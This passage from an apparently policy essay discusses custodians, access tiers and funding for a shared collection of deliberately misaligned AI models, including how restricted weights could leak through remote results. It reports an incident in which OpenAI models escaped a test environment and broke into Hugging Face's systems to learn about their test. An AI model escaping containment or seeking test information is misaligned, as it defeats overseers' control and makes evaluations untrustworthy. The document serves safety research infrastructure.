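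The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, lets researchers experiment on large open models without running them on their own computers. Researchers send code that reads or changes a model's internal activity, and the service returns the results. The service could in principle do the same for restricted models, but it would have to inspect the code and results much more closely. Its initial funding came from the National Science Foundation, which was also the main funder of the Yale center.

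Universities can provide curators who know the subject, but a collection that depends on one professor's grants may not survive that professor's retirement. Groups that publish fully documented models could also help. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases the training data, intermediate versions and final weights of its Olmo models, so a misaligned model built on one of them would have an unusually complete history.

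None of these bodies appears to have offered to keep a general collection of misaligned models. Their existing commitments are narrower.

| Candidate | Does now | Has offered | Only conceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stores models and scans them for malware | To stay open under Nvidia | A section with paid curators |
| Meridian Labs | Maintains testing software | To keep its tools open to all | Running the catalogue and standard tests |
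| AI developers | Make and study misaligned models | Some tools, data and models | Depositing private models with an outside custodian |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and funds shared tests | Short contracts for maintaining tests | Holding restricted models |
| NIST | Distributes reference materials | TrojAI's public models | Certifying reference models |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Runs experiments on open models | Remote access for researchers | Remote access to restricted models |
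| Universities and open-model groups | Publish their own models | Downloads and documentation | Employing curators for other groups' models |

### Deciding who gets which models

The danger of publishing a misaligned model depends more on what it can do, and on how much its makers have added to what is already public, than on its misalignment. A model that recommends Italian food too often is harmless. A small model that gives bad medical advice could hurt someone who trusted it, but anyone can already make one from a public base model and a published recipe. A model skilled at designing pathogens would be dangerous whether or not it hid that skill.

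| Access | Suitable models | Cost to replication |
|---|---|---|
| Public download | Defects added to public base models without new dangerous skills | Almost none |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Models with skills that could cause limited harm | Delays, and some researchers cannot take part |
| Remote experiments | Models with seriously dangerous skills, or private company models | Researchers depend on the custodian's computers and cannot retrain the model freely |
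| Prompts only | Models too dangerous even for remote experiments | Nobody outside can test tools that read internal activity |

Most existing models of this kind belong in the first row. The evidence from Cre-lox mice suggests that open access brings in new users and new kinds of research, so restrictions need a specific reason. Danger is one such reason, and keeping tests fair is another. AI systems that learn from the internet may find out what hidden behavior each public model has, much as GPT-5-mini could name many gene functions without reading a paper. A custodian could publish most of its harmless models but keep a few private for blind tests, as NIST did.

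Vetted access resembles a material transfer agreement, and standard terms would save time here too. The custodian should judge applicants on their security and purpose, not on what they expect to find. Otherwise, it could turn away the people most likely to challenge earlier results.

Even with a contract, a model is only as secure as the recipient's computers. Hugging Face illustrates its new security service with an alert about an access token, a kind of password, being used from two suspicious addresses. By the time the company revoked the token, someone had used it to view 60 private collections of files and copy 22 of them. Revoking a token stops further copying but does not recover the files. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information about the test they were taking. A store of private test models would be an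 obvious target for a similar break-in.

Remote experiments avoid giving out the model file, but the results can still leak it. Suppose a custodian lets each project download one gigabyte of results a day. Copying the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model would take 140 days, which leaves time to notice. But an AuditBench model differs from its public base model only by two adapters, which total about 4.5 gigabytes, so a user could copy them in five days. A restricted adapter on a public base model therefore needs a far lower daily limit.

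Prompt access reveals less, though a user can still train another model to imitate the original's answers, as Szablewski and colleagues did. A researcher who wanted to study the original's internal activity would find such an imitation a poor substitute.

Remote access also means that nobody can rerun the published experiments if the service closes. The custodian can reduce this risk by publishing each restricted file's hash, recording the software version used in each experiment and leaving a copy of the files with a second approved institution, so that a later user could repeat the experiments there.

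When it is unclear how dangerous a model is, it makes sense to start with remote access, because a custodian can widen access later but cannot recall a public file. Each restriction should have a review date, because otherwise harmless models could stay private indefinitely.

The choice of custodian also affects which misaligned models are judged too dangerous to publish. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, Huang opposes "premature restrictions" on models with public weights, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open models could help people develop biological weapons. Both may be sincere, but open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and compete with Anthropic's products, so neither company should make the final decision.

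### One center, several centers or a rule

A single center could apply the same tests to every model and gain experience with unusual ones. This arrangement best suits dangerous models and private test sets, since every additional site is another place they can leak from. One other secure site should still hold a copy. A single center would be a riskier choice for the whole field's records, because one canceled grant could stop all curation, as nearly happened to FlyBase.

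A federation is a group of institutions that keep their own collections but share a catalogue. It suits ordinary public models, for which wide availability matters more than secrecy. Fly centers divide their stocks because living flies take so much work to maintain. Institutions that hold model weights could each keep a complete public collection and divide the curation instead, with one curating deceptive models and another curating models that give biased advice. The catalogue would need to name the institution responsible for testing each model, because shared responsibility, which Europe's mouse repositories favor, can leave it unclear who should do the testing.

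Funders and conferences could also require researchers to deposit their models, training data and a standard record. This would address the incomplete documentation of new models, and a conference, like the editors of the fly newsletter, has something that authors want. But someone would have to check the deposits, since most authors ignored the *International Journal of Cancer*'s similar rule for cell lines until its staff checked. A conference also couldn't enforce the rule on a company that publishes its research only on its own website. Funders and conferences would have to accept deposits with restricted access, because otherwise researchers who work on dangerous models could comply only by making them public.

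These arrangements can work together. A deposit rule would bring in models, a federation would keep the public ones and their catalogue, and one or two secure institutions would hold the rest. The catalogue needs dedicated money first, because Hugging Face already stores the public files. The money could come from a fee on each deposit, which funders could include in research grants. If a curator costs $150,000 a year and handles 110 models, the fee would be about $1,400 per model. This would spread the cost across several funders, but income would fall whenever researchers made fewer new models, while old records would still need corrections. The catalogue would therefore also need a reserve or a long-term grant.
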